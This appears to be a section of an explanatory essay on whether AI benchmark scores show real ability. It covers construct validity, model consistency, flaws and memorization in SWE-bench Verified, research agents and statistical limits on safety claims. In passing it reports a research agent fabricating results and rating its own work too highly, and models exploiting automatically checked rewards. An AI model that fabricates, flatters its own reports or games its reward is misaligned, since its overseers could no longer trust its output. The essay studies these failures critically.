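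Someone who is 80% sure of each of the three added assumptions, given the earlier ones, should be only about 51% sure of the last claim (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The trial tested only the claim about meningitis, and McCarthy's cholera patient was a counterexample to the claim about infections.

Language models' skills can also vary a lot within one field. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person several hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A benchmark containing only training-run checks would have greatly overstated how much of the research the agents could do.

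### Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, applied it to language models, with 29 experts reviewing 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. (Bean also led the study of members of the public who used chatbots.)

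Construct validity includes content validity, which means that a test's tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, and predictive validity, which means that its scores predict later performance. Clinicopathological conferences lack content validity as a test of diagnosis in general, because none of the patients is healthy. The Leeds program's score of 91.8% had little predictive validity, since the program did much worse in other hospitals.

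About half of the benchmarks (53.4%) came with some evidence or argument that they were valid. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper often answered the questions differently. The review also stopped at 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at a conference.

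Bean and colleagues used GSM8K, a popular set of math problems, as an example. They considered it a generally valid test of grade-school math. But its creators also described it as useful for studying models' reasoning, and the problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, so a model could fail because it misread a sentence or multiplied wrongly. Models also did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original ones were in their training data.

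The choice of questions can limit a test in less obvious ways. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model that does well on one may still struggle with larger numbers, and its score would not show this.

### One model, many fields

MYCIN may be a poor guide to language models, though. Its knowledge consisted of rules that people had entered for one purpose, so its builders knew without testing that it couldn't do algebra. No score on meningitis cases could have been evidence of wider ability. Language models learn from text on almost every subject, and one model can diagnose patients, write software and work on mathematics. o1 outscored two doctors on emergency records, even though OpenAI didn't build it specifically for medicine. A win by such a model is much better evidence of broad ability than MYCIN's was.

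This objection is largely right, but wins in many fields could come either from one ability that carries over between fields or from many skills that the model learned separately. The software engineer Jay Kruer favors the second explanation. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026), he argues that AI companies can teach a model almost any specific task with clear levels of performance, but that models generalize well only to tasks close to their training tasks. If he is right, a long list of wins is better evidence of what developers chose to train than of how the model would do on something new.

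Comparing scores across several benchmarks can help separate these explanations, which a single benchmark can't do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions. Models that do well on one test of mathematical reasoning should also do well on others (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity). If newer models simply beat older ones on every test, the scores can't show whether the tests measure one shared ability or several that developers improved together.

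Another approach is to test models on newly written questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions cover 20 skills, from arithmetic to recognizing sarcasm, and the Google team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had gotten wrong.

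The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The team had chosen these questions because they were difficult for models, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail as soon as they leave familiar tasks.

### Right once and right every time

The models did worse when they had to be consistent. The questions came in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. On the strictest measure, a model passed a group only if it answered each of the four questions correctly four times. The top five models averaged 86% on this measure, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

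Some drop was inevitable, because a model with a 97% chance of answering any question correctly would be right on 16 tries in a row only 61% of the time (0.97^16) if its mistakes were random. The real models did better because they tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and 97.5% of the time on four tries in a row. Asking such a model again would seldom expose its mistakes, so getting the same answer twice shouldn't make a doctor much more confident in it.

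The results don't show that models are less consistent than people, because nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. Human volunteers working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. If their errors had been random, they would have gotten 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. The team had also dropped questions that two or more of the four volunteers missed, which raised the human score, and had looked for questions that models missed, which lowered the models' scores.

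More importantly, people and models struggled with different things. Across 19 skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were among their weakest at counting objects and reading text in images, two of the easiest skills for people.

Human exams rely on people finding roughly the same tasks easy and hard. A medical school doesn't check whether a student who can work out a rare diagnosis can also count the tablets in a photograph, but somebody has to check this for a model. Success in many difficult fields is therefore good evidence that a model will do well at other difficult tasks of the same kind, but weaker evidence that it can do all the simple tasks a job involves.

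### When the answer is what people want

A computer-checked proof avoids much of this problem. A program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the one before, so the theorem is true even if the model was lucky, had seen a similar argument or had failed a thousand times first.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a certain theorem on each independent try. In 500 tries, it has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and a proof checker rejects the failures. Another model treats patients correctly 99% of the time, but its chance of treating 500 patients without a mistake is only 0.7%. The first model is more useful despite its much lower success rate, because a proof needs only one success.

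According to Kruer, the best case for AI agents is a result like the 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The theorem states exactly what the model has to prove, and mathematicians have examined that statement for decades. Someone still has to translate it correctly into the proof checker's language, but that gap is small compared with the one between a written case and a hospital ward.

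A proof settles its own theorem, but it doesn't show how often the same model would succeed with other theorems, let alone outside mathematics. Few other jobs come with instructions as exact as the statement of a theorem. Kruer gives the example of processor design, where a project typically has about three times as many engineers specifying and checking the design as creating it.

### Code that passes its tests

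Software seems almost as easy to check as mathematics, because a computer can run the code. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems, a model received a report of a fault in an open-source program and wrote a fix. The fix counted as correct if it passed tests that the model couldn't see.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but later stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the instructions, so a programmer could fix the fault and still fail the tests.

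The flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark. This is well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% given on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. If none of these problems could be solved fairly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, leaving little room for real improvement.

Memorization also raised scores on the benchmark. Every model the auditors examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their published solutions, so each had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a detail that the instructions didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. So although the flawed tests lowered scores, they gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers.

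Even a fair test checks only what its writer thought to include. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure whether a program's maintainers would accept a change. More than 20 experienced developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A model might fix a fault in one place and leave the same fault in similar code nearby. The change could pass a test of the reported fault, but the maintainer would probably send it back.

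Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score when the benchmark launched in October 2026, at 45.5%. A change that meets every essential requirement can earn partial credit, so the score isn't the share of changes that maintainers would accept. The tasks were also different from those behind the 80.9% result, and probably harder, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the gap between passing tests and being acceptable. Cognition, which built the benchmark, also sells a coding agent. Even so, the benchmark's criteria are closer to what a software team needs than tests alone.

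Automatic scoring can also train a model toward the wrong goal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with rewards, warns that a model can exploit an automatically checked score that doesn't quite match the goal. For example, a common way of scoring search answers can reward imprecise ones.

### Research without an answer key

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that most tests of whether it can automate AI research cover only tasks with easily checked answers.

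A *Nature* news story describes a harder test by Kapoor's team. The researchers gave a system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers submitted to a major AI conference. One was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing to research each question and write a paper. The people who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

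The system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, reviewed the literature competently and caught some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when its method failed, and rated its own work too highly. It also left much of its time and computing unused.

Two papers from one system are a small sample. The graders may also have been hard to please, because they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Like MYCIN's early judges, they probably knew they were grading a machine's work. Still, the weaknesses they found are specific enough that harsh grading alone is unlikely to explain them.

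Agents also did badly on a task with a numerical score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI, a research group, in which agents tried to invent a better way of training a model. Their best effort achieved 15% of the improvement from a method that human researchers had recently published. The comparison was demanding, because the published method was a success and many human attempts fail. But a computer could measure the improvement, so the agents lacked a good idea rather than a way to check one. Whether AI does a task well therefore depends on more than whether someone can score the result.

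Those who expect the gap to close have some evidence too. Some experts told *Nature* that tighter controls on the system would fix part of the problem, and Kapoor's team is improving its setup and plans to repeat the test with newer models. Models have also quickly become more consistent. On the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%.

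Developers can also train models on open-ended tasks directly. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), researchers trained models on ordinary chat requests, using another model to score the answers. The models improved at open-ended tasks, and they improved at math and code almost as much as models trained on math problems with checkable answers. This suggests that models can improve without an answer key.

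In the same study, however, training with an automatic checker produced only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever questions the researchers used. Better math scores therefore don't guarantee better open-ended work, which is part of Kapoor's argument. The experiments also used small models and single replies. A model that learns to write a better reply may still be unable to manage a six-day research project.

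### Why safety is a separate claim

A high average score can hide rare, severe errors. Suppose two programs each score 99% by choosing the right treatment for 990 of 1,000 patients. The first program's ten mistakes each delay a patient's recovery by a day. The second makes nine mistakes like that and sends home one patient with meningitis, who dies. A third program that scores 98%, with 20 minor mistakes, would be safer than the second.

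Good results in a developer's own tests don't establish safety either. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool made by the medical records company Epic to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic found the tool accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

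Even a test with no dangerous errors at all leaves some doubt. If a program makes a dangerous error in a share *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher error rate, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance.

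| Cases without a dangerous error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (3/*n* is too rough here and gives 30%) |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

MYCIN never missed a treatable organism in its ten cases, but that record is compatible with missing such an organism in about a quarter of similar patients. One dangerous error in *n* cases raises the upper confidence limit on the error rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take roughly 4,700 cases instead of 3,000.

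The formula works only if the cases are independent and resemble the patients the program will treat. Asking a model 300 questions ten times each isn't equivalent to testing it on 3,000 patients, because models often repeat their mistakes. Thirty thousand cases without an error, from a clinic that sends its emergencies elsewhere, would also be weak evidence of how the program handles emergencies. The investigators also have to learn of the errors, and they may not if a patient who was wrongly sent home goes to another hospital.

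A fatal error rate that sounds low can still be too high. If a program treats a million patients a year and makes a fatal error with 1 in 10,000 of them, 100 people die each year. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many fatal errors doctors would make with the same patients, and measuring such a low rate takes as many cases for doctors as it does for the program. A new version of the program may also fail where the old one didn't, so its developer can't rely on the old version's clean record alone.
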